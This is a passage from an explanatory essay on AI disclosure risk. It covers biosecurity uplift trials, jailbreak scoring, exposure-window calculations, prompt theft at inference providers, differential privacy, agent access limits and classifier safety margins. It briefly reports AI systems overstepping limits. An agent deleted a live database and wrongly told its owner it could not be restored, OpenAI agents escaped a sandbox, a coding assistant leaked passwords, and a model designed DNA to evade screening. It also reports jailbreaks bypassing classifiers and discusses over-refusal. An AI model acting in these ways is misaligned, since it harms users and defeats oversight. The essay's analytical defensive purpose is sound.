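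A newsletter post, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that accuracy was about 5% without models and 17% with them. That is a ratio of 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably comes from the paper's statistical adjustments. Someone who gets 17% of hard questions right is still wrong most of the time, and one wrong answer can ruin a long project. But their accuracy might improve, since the models alone were more accurate than the people using them.

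The gap between the on-screen figure of 4.16 and the laboratory figure of 1.42 is a good reason to distrust claims of danger based on test scores alone. In the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a widely used set of troubleshooting questions, the leading model scored 43.8% and virologists scored 22.1% in their own specialities, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. Some developers acknowledge the limits of such scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a new model, warns that the same test doesn't measure how much the model improves a user's experiments.

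Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, went beyond test questions. Five teams of three non-experts planned a catastrophic biological attack on paper, using a version that did not refuse requests. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Expert testers said the model tended to suggest complicated designs over simpler ones that were likely to work, occasionally made serious errors, and presented invented numbers as confidently as real ones. They also found that it was more helpful to people who already knew more.

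A harmless exercise in the same assessment produced stronger evidence of uplift. Six pairs, each with a biologist and an expert in using AI models, designed a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The biologist was a plant disease specialist in three pairs and a generalist in the other three. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs. The pairs had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The sample was very small, and nobody tested the plans on plants. Still, the results suggest that a model does more than repeat what a search engine would find.

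Such exercises depend on the judgement of a handful of people. MCNAIR, in an outside review of Anthropic's later assessment of Mythos 5.1, objects that some of the evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three commenting on chemical weapons. Anthropic has become less confident as its models have improved. According to ABC7 Chicago's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), the company says that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that for today's models "we cannot make that same assurance". Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, considers the net effect of current chatbots on biological risk fairly limited and worries more about models trained directly on genetic data, according to Enikos' *New York Times*, a Greek summary of that newspaper's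 reporting.

This evidence suggests that a dangerous answer gave most beginners little extra help in mid-2025 and probably gives them more now. People with some training are likely to gain the most, because they can ask precise questions and catch errors, but there seem to be no laboratory trials with this group.

Another problem is that good trials are slow. METR notes that developers released four frontier models while this trial was running. It proposes about two trials a year, with quicker tests in between, and accepts that a model might run at somewhat higher risk for a few months before a trial shows that its safeguards need tightening. METR says this makes sense only for releases that the developer can reverse. Even then, tightening the safeguards wouldn't take back the answers people had collected in those months.

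### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic's proposed score for jailbreak severity includes the comparison with other sources. In an invented example, a toy company hides 200 prizes in city parks and runs a chatbot that gives hints but must not name the hiding places. A player finds a wording that makes the chatbot name them.

| Criterion | What raises the score | The treasure hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user gets far more than existing tools offer | High, because nobody outside the company knows the locations |
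| Breadth | The same technique works for many tasks | Low, because it works for only one park |
| Ease of weaponisation | The technique needs little skill and few attempts | High, because it works the first time |
| Discoverability | Others can easily obtain the technique | Low, until the player posts it on a forum |

If a printed guide to the prizes were already on sale, the capability gain would be close to zero and the company could take its time. If the player posts his wording online, discoverability rises within minutes, even though the chatbot has not changed. A company should therefore rescore a jailbreak whenever such circumstances change.

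Suppose the company blocks the wording within an hour, but the player already has a list of 12 hiding places. If the prizes are plastic eggs, an employee can move all 12 that evening and make the list worthless. If they are bronze plaques set into stone walls, the list stays accurate as long as the walls stand, yet this version of the hunt gets the same four scores as the one with eggs.

Anthropic designed the score for attacks on software, where much of the dangerous information resembles the eggs. The score may need changes for biology because its examples of ease are about prompting, such as whether a technique works on the first try or needs many retries. In a biological project, most of the effort comes after the chatbot has answered.

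### Dangerous information that expires, and information that doesn't

Information about a software flaw can stay public and still become much less dangerous as people update their computers. In March 2017, Microsoft repaired a flaw in Windows. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a stolen tool for exploiting it, and in May criminals used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. The repair had been available for two months, but many organisations hadn't installed it. Anyone who saved the tool still has it, but it doesn't work on an up-to-date computer.

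A working method for making a pathogen or a poison doesn't expire like this, and it may become more useful with time. Someone who received a partly wrong answer in 2025 can paste it into a better model in 2028 and ask what is missing. Laboratory equipment may also get cheaper. Skills do fade without use, as MacKenzie and Spinardi argued, but a patient person can practise again.

Since nobody can repair the target, defenders have to make the method harder to carry out. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In June 2026, scientists and AI executives signed an open letter asking for stricter controls of this kind, Enikos reports. The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts praised with reservations, according to a *Science* article listed in Homeland Security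 Newswire's *Our Picks*.

AI models may help people get around such screening. In a test by Anthropic, Mythos 5 designed DNA that would pass at least one screening method for 2 of 10 pathogens. The model fell short of Anthropic's lower threshold for concern, which required all 10, and Anthropic wasn't confident that the test predicts real-world success.

A vaccine is the closest equivalent to a software patch, because it can make a particular germ far less dangerous however many people know how to grow it. But vaccines take much longer to produce than software updates. In the Covid-19 pandemic, about eleven months passed between the publication of the virus's genome and the first authorisations of fully tested vaccines in Western countries, which was far faster than usual. Many people then declined the vaccine. Vaccines also don't exist for most poisons.

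Police rely on would-be attackers doing something others can notice, such as buying materials. European Union rules restrict public sales of several chemicals used in homemade explosives and require sellers to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. Recipes for such explosives have circulated for decades. Governments gave up on recalling them and made the ingredients harder to buy.

Like changing a password, these defences work against copies that nobody knows about, regardless of whether the attacker learned the method from a chatbot or a former colleague. Unlike a new password, each of them only lowers the attacker's chance of success. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that RAND, an American research organisation, considers no single safeguard sufficient and recommends combining limits on access, screening of ingredients, detection of misuse, and deterrence. The United Kingdom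 has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon.

### Two attempts to take weapons knowledge back

In March 1979, the US government asked a court to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, said he had worked it out from unclassified sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he blocked publication because he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". Biosecurity experts now make much the same argument about chatbots.

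The order lasted about six months. During that time, a researcher for the magazine's side found a report with sensitive details on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Officials had declassified it by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who followed the case, wrote his own account of the bomb in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. One of them, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed it on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

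The court only had to stop an article that hadn't yet gone to press, which is easier than recalling information, and it still failed. Its order bound the magazine, but other people could reach similar conclusions from the same sources, and they learned from the lawsuit that there was something worth finding. Nobody is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the article's help. Building one takes an enormous industry, and that was the barrier that mattered, not access to the text. If a court tried to suppress a method that one person could carry out in a garage, its order might fail in the same way, with much worse results.

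The second attempt followed a disclosure by the government itself. In March 2006, American officials started posting documents captured in Iraq on a public website. Members of Congress had pressed for this, hoping that volunteers would find evidence about Iraq's weapons programmes. That spring, United Nations inspectors persuaded the officials to remove a document about nerve agents, but the site stayed open. Officials later added papers on Iraq's nuclear research from before the 1991 Gulf War, which experts told the New York Times went beyond what was otherwise public. They took the whole site down on 2 November 2006, after the newspaper asked about it.

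Withdrawing the nuclear papers took only hours once the decision was made, but they had already been online for weeks, on a website meant to get strangers to download and study its contents. There is no public record of who kept copies, and no known case of anyone using them to build a weapon. The episode is good evidence that the withdrawal came too late to recover the papers, but we can't tell from it how much harm their release caused.

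A chatbot gives its answer privately to one person, which makes containment easier in some ways. There may be only one copy, and the account may identify the person who has it, so the police could visit him before he acts. The developer can also fix the problem quietly, without drawing attention to the answer as the lawsuit against *The Progressive* did to its article. But privacy also keeps outsiders from raising the alarm. UN inspectors read the Iraqi website in 2006 and complained, whereas only the developer can see a private conversation, and OpenAI didn't tell the authorities when it banned users who had asked ChatGPT about poisons. If a hundred people receive the same answer separately, someone has to find all hundred copies, because there is no single publication to stop.

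A chatbot can also keep helping after its first answer, for example by identifying which of the user's steps went wrong. Readers of Morland's article or the Iraqi papers could not get that help from the documents. Fixing the chatbot can at least stop this further help.

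## How much of the harm can a faster fix prevent?

A faster fix prevents only the disclosures that haven't happened yet. Their number depends on how often the fault discloses something and how long it lasts. A short calculation shows how these two factors combine. Its numbers are illustrative because developers rarely publish the real ones.

Suppose a fault causes r harmful disclosures a day, counting only those that reach someone who will do harm with the information, and the exposure window lasts T days. The expected number of harmful disclosures is then rT. To find the chance of at least one, divide the window into n short intervals, each with a chance of rT/n of containing a disclosure. The chance that all of them pass without one is (1 − rT/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−rT) as the intervals get shorter. The chance of at least one is therefore

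1 − e^(−rT)

A fault that causes one harmful disclosure every ten days on average has r = 0.1.

| Exposure window (T) | Expected harmful disclosures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3 | 95% |
| 3 days | 0.3 | 26% |
| 6 hours (0.25 days) | 0.025 | 2.5% |

A developer who fixes this fault within six hours will probably prevent every harmful disclosure, leaving nothing to recall, but one who takes a month almost certainly won't.

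A faster fix is less likely to prevent every harmful disclosure when a fault causes them frequently. With r = 10, even the six-hour window leaves a 92% chance of at least one. But the expected number still falls from 300 to 2.5, which matters a great deal to the people whose files stay private.

### Noticing, repairing and rolling out

The developer has to notice the fault, repair it, and then get the repair to every user. People who praise fast patching are usually praising the repair, which may be the shortest of these steps.

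Suppose the developer takes 20 days to notice the fault and 10 days to repair it, and the repair reaches everyone at once. Cutting the repair to one day shortens the window from 30 days to 21, which lowers the chance of a harmful disclosure from 95% to only 88%. If the developer instead noticed the fault within a day and still took 10 days to repair it, the chance would be 67%. If each step took a day, it would be 18%.

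The faster fix cuts the expected number of disclosures from 3 to 2.1, which spares almost a third of the victims. The chance of at least one disclosure falls only from 95% to 88%, which understates that benefit but means the fix probably won't spare everyone.

A fault in Microsoft's Copilot let the assistant summarise emails labelled confidential. Microsoft started to deploy a patch within three hours of first logging the problem on 3 February 2026, according to a log seen by The Stack. But the fault went back to at least 21 January, and on 20 February the patch had still reached only the majority of affected systems, according to TechInformed. Finding the cause and starting the patch took about 0.4% of a window of at least 30 days, so doing both instantly would have made little difference to customers.

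Office365ITPros says customers first reported the fault on 21 January, long before Microsoft logged it, so much of the delay may have come from getting those reports to the right people. The Stack is less sure what happened on 21 January, and says it could also be the date an update introduced the fault.

A slow roll-out does less damage than an equally long delay in noticing the flaw, because some customers get the patch early. If a patch reaches customers at a steady rate over 17 days, the average wait is 8.5 days.

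A leak is hardest to notice when the people who receive the information keep quiet about it. Security researchers can test for this by planting canaries, which are fake secrets that raise an alarm when someone uses them. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a large test by the security company Dragos. From July to November 2026, HD Moore's team sent about two million prompts to AI services, many of them through OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to the companies that run the models. Each prompt contained a web address or fake credential that appeared in no other prompt, so any use of it proved that someone had read that prompt (Network Security Magazine, *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*).

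The test found break-ins at at least three of the companies running the models. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, the earliest dated from mid-July, and none of the three companies knew about its break-in until Dragos contacted it. Their engineers couldn't fix a break-in they didn't know about, however fast they worked. The test's prompts were bait, but the same machines were handling real customers' requests, which the intruders almost certainly copied too.

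Techno-Science's *Geheimnisse, die KI anvertraut wurden, von Unbekannten ausgenutzt* points out that the experiment doesn't show that every AI company leaks. We also can't calculate r from the experiment, because dividing the couple of hundred keys that intruders stole in the largest case by two million prompts would mix the companies that leaked with those that didn't.

OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three companies, notified all potentially affected customers and begun adapting the canary method for its own testing. Regular tests should reveal thefts sooner, but only when somebody uses the bait. They would not detect a thief who reads a medical question and does nothing with it.

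Someone who sees a possible disclosure may not be able to tell whether it is real. In 2026 an employee of Meta was discussing fishing weather with Muse, the company's assistant, when it displayed two bank balances, one of them $2,722.58, although he had never given it any banking information. Meta suggested that the assistant might have invented the figures, according to Business Today's *Meta's Muse AI raises privacy concerns after accessing Signal messages*. That is plausible, since language models often invent such details. But until Meta's engineers find out where the figures came from, they can't tell whether they need to fix a fault that mixes up users' data.

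### Exposure windows in practice

Published accounts give the length of some exposure windows, but companies often don't know or don't say when a fault began. Two of the cases below involve companies that run models for others. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* reports that Novita sent some customers' requests to the wrong company because of a routing mistake, and that an intruder broke into a server at Phala. Another case is a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that could have exposed Gmail messages. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Fixes Flaw That Left Gmail Data Vulnerable* gives the tool's launch date.

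| Fault | Start | End | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT showed subscribers' billing details to others | 1 a.m. on 20 March 2023, with earlier cases possible | 10 a.m. the same day | 9 hours, perhaps more | OpenAI |
| Bypass of Claude Fable 5's safeguards | 9 June 2026, when the model came out | 12 June 2026 | Over 3 days | Anthropic |
| ChatGPT shared links could expose private chats | Unknown (reported 18 October 2026) | 26 October 2026 | At least 8 days | Infobae |
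| Intruder on a Phala server | 21 October 2026 | 22 October, possibly 8 November | 1 to 18 days | ENTER.CO |
| Copilot ignored confidentiality labels | Unknown (21 January 2026 or earlier) | After 20 February 2026 for some customers | At least 30 days | TechInformed |
| 302.ai left files open on a server | Unknown (found early August 2026) | About a month later | At least a month | TechRadar |
| Novita sent requests to the wrong company | 28 May 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 167 days | ENTER.CO |
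| Deep Research could expose Gmail messages | Unknown (the tool launched in February 2025) | By 3 September 2025 | At most about 7 months | PYMNTS |

Half of these windows have no known start. The list also leaves out any fault nobody has noticed, and those may well have the longest windows. Typical windows are therefore probably longer than the table shows.

A long window doesn't always mean a serious disclosure. Novita's mistake lasted 167 days, but the requests went to MiniMax, the company that had developed the models the customers were asking for. Phala's server may have been open to the intruder for only a day or two, yet the intruder came away with working credentials. (ENTER.CO says that both companies were among the three that OpenRouter removed. As of 1 December, OpenRouter had not said which three those were, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind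 OpenRouter* (2026).)

### What follows a disclosure

Once somebody has the information, the harm depends on other quantities. Suppose a disclosure causes harm at a rate of h a year to begin with, and this fades at a rate d, so that after t years it has fallen to h × e^(−dt). Adding up all the future harm gives h/d. If later measures, such as changing a password, prevent a share m of that total, the harm that remains is

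(1 − m) × h/d

The figures below are again invented, in arbitrary units of harm. The leaked password opens a valuable account, and its owner changes it after a week. The leaked genome causes less harm per year than the password, but for much longer, and the law prevents a little of that harm.

| | Password | Genome |
|---|---|---|
| Harm a year at first (h) | 100 | 1 |
| Rate at which it fades (d) | 0.5 | 0.02 |
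| Total if nobody does anything (h/d) | 200 | 50 |
| Share that later measures prevent (m) | 99% | 10% |
| Harm that remains | 2 | 45 |

The password is four times as harmful as the genome at first, but it causes less than a twentieth as much harm in total. The formula does not include T, so the person whose genome was disclosed faces the same 45 units of harm whether the developer fixed the fault an hour or a year after the disclosure.

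The speed of the fix still affects the total, because the expected harm from the whole fault is the number of disclosures multiplied by the harm from each:

rT × (1 − m) × h/d

With r = 0.1, cutting the window from 30 days to 3 prevents about 122 units of harm if the fault discloses genomes, and about 5 if it discloses passwords. A fast fix therefore prevents the most harm when the information can't be revoked. The claim that fast patching offers "almost no remedy" is true for people whose information is already out, but it would be a poor reason to patch slowly.

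The harm from a disclosure that has already happened does depend on how soon the owner hears about it. In the password example, 99% of the harm was still to come after a week, so changing the password then was soon enough. Owners of stolen cloud keys may have much less time. Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes an experiment in which a security company leaked working Amazon keys with limited permissions. The first attempt to use one came after 17 minutes on average, and after 9 at the fastest. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) reports that thieves took 53 fake keys in six days from servers he had set up as bait, and tried each one within ten seconds.

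If half of the remaining harm from a leaked key happens each day, revoking it after an hour prevents 97% of the harm, and revoking it after a week prevents less than 1%. The one-day halving time is a guess, and thieves probably find keys faster on public websites and open servers than inside an AI service. But when Dragos planted keys in prompts, thieves tested some within hours and then used them for tens of thousands of requests, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*.

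A developer who finds that an assistant has disclosed keys should warn their owners before working out exactly what went wrong. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes an engineer whose coding assistant needed one access token from a file but sent the whole file, including live passwords, to an outside AI service in 10 sessions over three weeks. Correcting the assistant's instructions would have prevented further disclosures, but protecting the accounts required new passwords, which the assistant itself eventually recommended. There is no sign that a thief saw the old ones.

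The formula may be too optimistic for a genome. It assumes that harm fades steadily, but a leaked genome can become more revealing with time.

### When disclosures come in bursts

The calculation also assumes that harmful disclosures happen independently and at a steady rate. This is reasonable for a bug that occasionally mixes up two users, but not for a jailbreak, which people share with each other.

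Suppose that for 20 days only a few people know how to get a chatbot to disclose something, and r is 0.1. Then one of them posts the method on a forum, and r jumps to 20. The expected number of disclosures is 2 before the post and grows by 20 each day after it. If the developer blocks the method within a day of the post, the total is about 22, and if the fix takes ten days, it is about 202. Repair speed matters far more here than in the earlier example, and the developer may also notice the fault sooner because the post is public. Anthropic says it is setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, which makes sense if most disclosures follow publication.

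Publishing a flaw can expose users of other products too. The ChatGPT flaw involving shared links was in MathLive, a component that other websites can use. OpenAI had protected its own users by the time the researchers published the method on 28 October, but Infobae reports that MathLive's developers didn't release a version with safer default settings until 31 October. Other websites that used MathLive in the same way may have been vulnerable for those three days, and for longer if they were slow to update.

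Disclosures can also come in batches. Together AI, another company that runs models, reported that an AI coding agent had exposed one of the company's credentials on GitHub. In a single theft, an outsider used it to download stored samples of customers' prompts from June and July, according to both ENTER.CO and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商*.

The chance of any harm depends on whether disclosures happen separately or in a batch. An average of three harmful disclosures in 30 days could come from separate disclosures, or from a one-in-ten chance of a single theft that exposes 30 people. The chance of at least one harmful disclosure is 95% in the first case and about 10% in the second, where a fix after three days lowers it to 1%. But if the theft happens on the first day, even a fix later that day protects none of the 30 people, because the theft exposes them all at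 once.

### One recipient or a thousand

Multiplying the number of harmful disclosures by the harm from each assumes that every one adds the same amount, but sometimes a single disclosure does most of the harm. If a company's only serious competitor learns its formula on the first day, preventing nine further disclosures helps the company very little. In such cases, the expected harm depends mainly on the chance of at least one disclosure, which the faster fix in the earlier example lowered by only seven percentage points.

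Most recipients, on the other hand, may do nothing. Suppose a fault shows a thousand customers' files to strangers over a week, each file to a different stranger, and one stranger in a thousand would misuse what they saw. There is a 63% chance that at least one of them does. If the developer fixes the fault within an hour, strangers see about 6 files and the chance falls to 0.6%. A fast fix helps most in this case, because the few files that do get out will probably reach people who won't misuse them.

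The case is much weaker when recipients sought out the information, as people who ask a chatbot for weapons advice do. Nobody has a good estimate of how many recipients in either group would do harm. Without one, we can use the formula to find which delays matter, but not to predict how much harm a real fault will do.

### Is disclosure the clearest case?

Fixing an AI system doesn't undo any kind of harm it has already done. If an assistant pays a bill twice, patching it won't return the money, but the bank might. Disclosure can therefore be the clearest case of irreversible harm only if other remedies also tend to fail.

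If an AI agent schedules a wrong payment for Friday, someone has until Friday to cancel it, but a disclosure is complete as soon as the answer appears on the recipient's screen.

Unlike a double payment, a disclosed copy also leads to further copies. Techno-Science reports that someone in China opened one of the unique links from the Dragos experiment 24 days after the team sent it, and that several other devices then opened it too. Another link ended up in a Chinese company's internal chat.

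The recipient also has little reason to give the information back. Someone who receives another person's money by mistake generally owes it back, and a court can take it from their account. But someone who receives a trade secret can return the document and still know the secret.

Finally, a correction cannot undo the disclosure of a true secret. In 2023, ChatGPT wrongly said that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he had helped to expose it. Anyone who believed the story would change their mind on learning the facts. If a chatbot accurately disclosed that a mayor had been treated for addiction, he could only confirm it, refuse to comment or lie.

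The strongest reason against calling disclosure the clearest case of irreversible harm is that AI systems can also kill people. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Uber suspended its tests the next day, about as fast as a company can withdraw a system, but that could not help her. If "clearest" means most irreversible, a death is a clearer case than any disclosure, because nobody can make it less harmful afterwards.

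Deleting data is usually easier to reverse than disclosing it. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor. The agent told him that he couldn't restore it, but he managed to. Companies keep backups so that they can recover deleted data, but a disclosure can't be undone because other people may keep copies. Deletion is permanent only when no other copy exists, as with a researcher's only recording of a dying language.

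Some disclosures can also be made harmless, as the password example showed, so they are easier to remedy than many other AI failures. If an owner revokes a stolen key in time, she may lose only ten minutes. The claim is much more convincing for facts that stay true and useful for years than for disclosures in general.

Many disclosures also cause no harm because nobody reads or uses the information. An email with a stranger's billing details can sit unopened until its recipient deletes it. But the person whose details it contained usually can't find out whether anyone opened it, so she may replace her card and watch her account for months even if nobody did.

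## What has to be done before a disclosure, and what does it cost?

An insurer's customer can't replace her medical history, so protections have to be working before a stranger opens her file. The insurer pays for them every day, even on days when nothing would have leaked without them. Some protections also make models less accurate or lead them to refuse harmless questions, so a developer has to decide how much protection is worth having.

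### Cleaning the training data

The easiest way to protect personal data is to remove repeats from the training text. Models trained on the Enron emails rarely output an address that occurred only once. Keeping just one copy of each address would presumably have made most of the often-repeated ones about as hard to extract.

A program can easily remove identical pages by computing a short fingerprint of each page and discarding any page whose fingerprint matches an earlier one. But this misses text repeated across pages that otherwise differ, such as an email signature below different messages or a plumber's phone number in forty directories with different layouts. To catch those repeats, the developer has to search for the repeated string itself, and that search will also find proverbs and legal definitions that the model should learn well.

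Developers also repeat good text on purpose. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with a billion weights that Google trained to protect the privacy of its training data. The training drew more heavily on some sources than on others, so a document could appear up to seven times, though documents from most sources appeared fewer than three times.

A developer can also delete identifiers such as phone numbers and email addresses, as Google did with some personal information before training VaultGemma. Programs usually find these details by their format, so they would miss a description like "the yellow house behind the bakery", which may be all a stalker needs to find someone. They also can't easily tell a business number from a private one. A filter that deletes every phone number removes crisis helplines too, so the developer has to keep a list of exceptions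 or let the assistant look those numbers up.

### Differential privacy

Cleaning works only on details that somebody thought to look for. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, whether or not anyone recognised the record as private. Let S be the training data and S′ the same data with one record removed. A training procedure A is differentially private if, for every such pair and every collection F of possible models,

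Pr[A(S) ∈ F] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(S′) ∈ F] + δ

and the same holds with S and S′ swapped. This is close to the definition of unlearning, except that nobody has to unlearn anything afterwards. The model that learned from a woman's forum post already behaves much like one that never saw it.

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can influence the model. If ε and δ were both zero, the model could learn nothing from its data, and a larger ε gives weaker protection. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, ε is at most 2, and δ is about one in nine billion. Since e² is about 7.4, a model that would have a 0.01% chance of revealing the woman's street if trained without her post has at most about a 0.07% chance if trained with it.

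In ordinary training, a program calculates an adjustment to the model's weights from each record in a batch, then applies the total. Differentially private training shrinks any adjustment above a fixed size and adds random noise to the total before applying it. The noise hides what any one record contributed, but the model can still learn a pattern found in thousands of records. The batches must be enormous to keep the noise from obscuring those patterns. Google used about 518,000 sequences per batch and ran the training on 2,048 specialised chips.

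Sinha and colleagues then ran the standard extraction test on about a million passages from the training data. They found no memorised passages, even when they counted near matches. Every earlier Gemma model, trained without differential privacy, had memorised a measurable share.

The guarantee is much weaker for repeated text because each copy counts as a separate record. With k copies, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). Ignoring δ, which stays tiny here, the limits for the woman's street are as follows.

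| Sequences containing the address | Highest chance the guarantee allows |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.07% |
| 2 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 4 | 30% |
| 5 or more | No limit |

These are worst cases, and the true chance may be far lower. But the guarantee is of little use to someone whose address five websites have copied, or whose page was in a document that Google used seven times. The test of a million passages is also weak evidence about such people, because passages drawn evenly from a web-sized collection mostly occur once or twice, and models rarely memorise those. VaultGemma may well have memorised some often-repeated text that this test was unlikely to find.

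### What privacy does to accuracy

VaultGemma is considerably less capable than Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size that Google trained without differential privacy. Sinha and colleagues compare both with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
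| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |

They conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. The gap is widest for general knowledge, which makes sense because obscure facts, like private details, occur in only a few records, so the training procedure can't distinguish between them.

A model that hasn't learned a fact may also make one up. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked several models to write encyclopedia articles and used software to check each claim against the real article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although it came out before any of those articles existed. The software's results didn't always match human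 judgments, but people who checked a sample from other models also found more unsupported claims after private training.

In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. With ε at 13 or below, the model learned none of them, even those that appeared 900 times in the training data. This is reassuring about phone numbers, because it shows that what happens in practice can be far from the worst case in the first table. But VaultGemma did learn some facts, with a stricter ε and far more training data, so this tiny experiment's result doesn't carry over directly.

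Differential privacy replaces some true disclosures with false statements. This is generally a good trade because false statements can be corrected, but it is a bad one for a hospital if its model invents a drug dose and a patient takes it. The method is better suited to models that work on text the user supplies, for example by sorting or rewriting messages, than to models that people consult for facts.

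VaultGemma is an open-weight model, and its protection is in the weights, so nobody who downloads it can switch the protection off, whereas they could switch off an output filter.

A hospital that wants to use its own patients' notes can start from an ordinary general model and apply differential privacy only to the fine-tuning, which reduces accuracy less than applying it to all of the training. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on articles about AI, 37.7% of its claims were correct without differential privacy, 33.8% with ε at 16 and 31.6% with ε at 8. This approach protects only the notes, and Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model private can create "a false sense of security", because the general model may already have memorised other personal data. The hospital should also count all of one patient's notes as a single record. Otherwise a patient with thirty appointments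 has thirty records, and her protection is as weak as that of an address that appears thirty times in the training data.

### Limiting what assistants can reach

When an assistant reads a customer's file to answer a question, private training does not protect that file. The software has to check whether the person asking may see it, and the timing of that check matters.

Many workplace assistants search an index, which is a prepared copy of the company's documents. If the index also copies the permissions, those copies can be out of date. A manager who leaves the redundancy project on Monday could still get the plan from the assistant until the index is rebuilt on Sunday. Software can prevent this by checking permissions in the original system each time it retrieves a document. This makes each answer slightly slower, and if the permission system fails, the assistant has to return nothing.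 Correcting the permissions themselves takes more work, since somebody has to go through thousands of old folders to find mistakes like the overshared salary spreadsheet.

Agents need limits on what they can do as well as on what they can read. An agent that books travel needs access to a calendar and a spending limit, but it doesn't need the whole inbox. If it can't open the inbox, an attacker who hides instructions on a hotel's website can't make it send the emails anywhere. Some agents need both private files and the web, and the company can block those agents from sending data to any address it hasn't approved.

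Companies can also give an agent keys that stop working after an hour, so a leaked key expires even if nobody notices the leak. This isn't always fast enough, since thieves may try a leaked key within minutes, but a key that expires in an hour is much better than one that works for years.

These limits make agents less convenient. People get tired of approving requests and may start approving them without reading them. A limit also helps only if the agent can't get around it, and OpenAI's agents found ways out of a sandbox and into a government server.

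For shared conversations, a safer default would be a link that only named people can open, that expires after a month and that carries an instruction for search engines not to list it. Someone who wants to publish a conversation could still do so through a separate step with a plain warning. If ChatGPT's links had worked this way in 2025, Google would have had little to list, and the ShareChat researchers would have found mostly dead links. The recipients could still have kept copies. This default would cause users small annoyances, such as returning to a friend's useful conversation and finding that the link had expired.

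### Safety margins

Developers put classifiers in front of the model to keep dangerous technical detail from users. A classifier estimates how likely a request is to be harmful and blocks it if the estimate passes a threshold the developer chooses. Anthropic deliberately sets this threshold low for cybersecurity questions, so that Fable 5's classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless. It calls this range of extra blocked requests a safety margin.

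Because of the margin, a jailbreak that only slightly misleads the classifier gets the user an answer that was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic puts the jailbreaks reported by the end of June 2026, including Amazon's, in this category. It worries more about narrow jailbreaks that unlock one harmful task, and most about universal ones that unlock a whole class of them. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June.

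Harmless questions greatly outnumber dangerous ones, so wrongly blocking even a small percentage of them can affect many people. If 100 of a million biology questions are dangerous, a lenient classifier might stop 90 of those and 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000 harmless questions. A strict one might stop 99 dangerous questions and 2% of the rest, or about 20,000. The strict classifier blocks nine more dangerous questions, but also about 19,000 more harmless ones. Most people would accept those extra refusals if one of the nine answers would have led to a serious poisoning, but the company can't know this when it decides how strict the classifier should be.

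Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger margin than any earlier model and expected this to frustrate users. The classifier Anthropic added after Amazon's report caused even more false alarms, mostly in routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic then loosened the biology safeguards on 7 August 2026 and reported about 85% fewer "fallbacks", in which the system hands a question to a less capable model. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* calls the change a careful bet. Some questions about lab results and symptoms now get through. If Anthropic was right to make the change, more than four in five of the earlier fallbacks did not protect anyone.

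According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the newest cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests, partly because the model may now look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. Some of the improvement therefore comes from allowing more requests rather than from a more accurate classifier. The next version, Fable 5.1, will list vulnerabilities on request, which Amazon's researchers needed a bypass to achieve in June.

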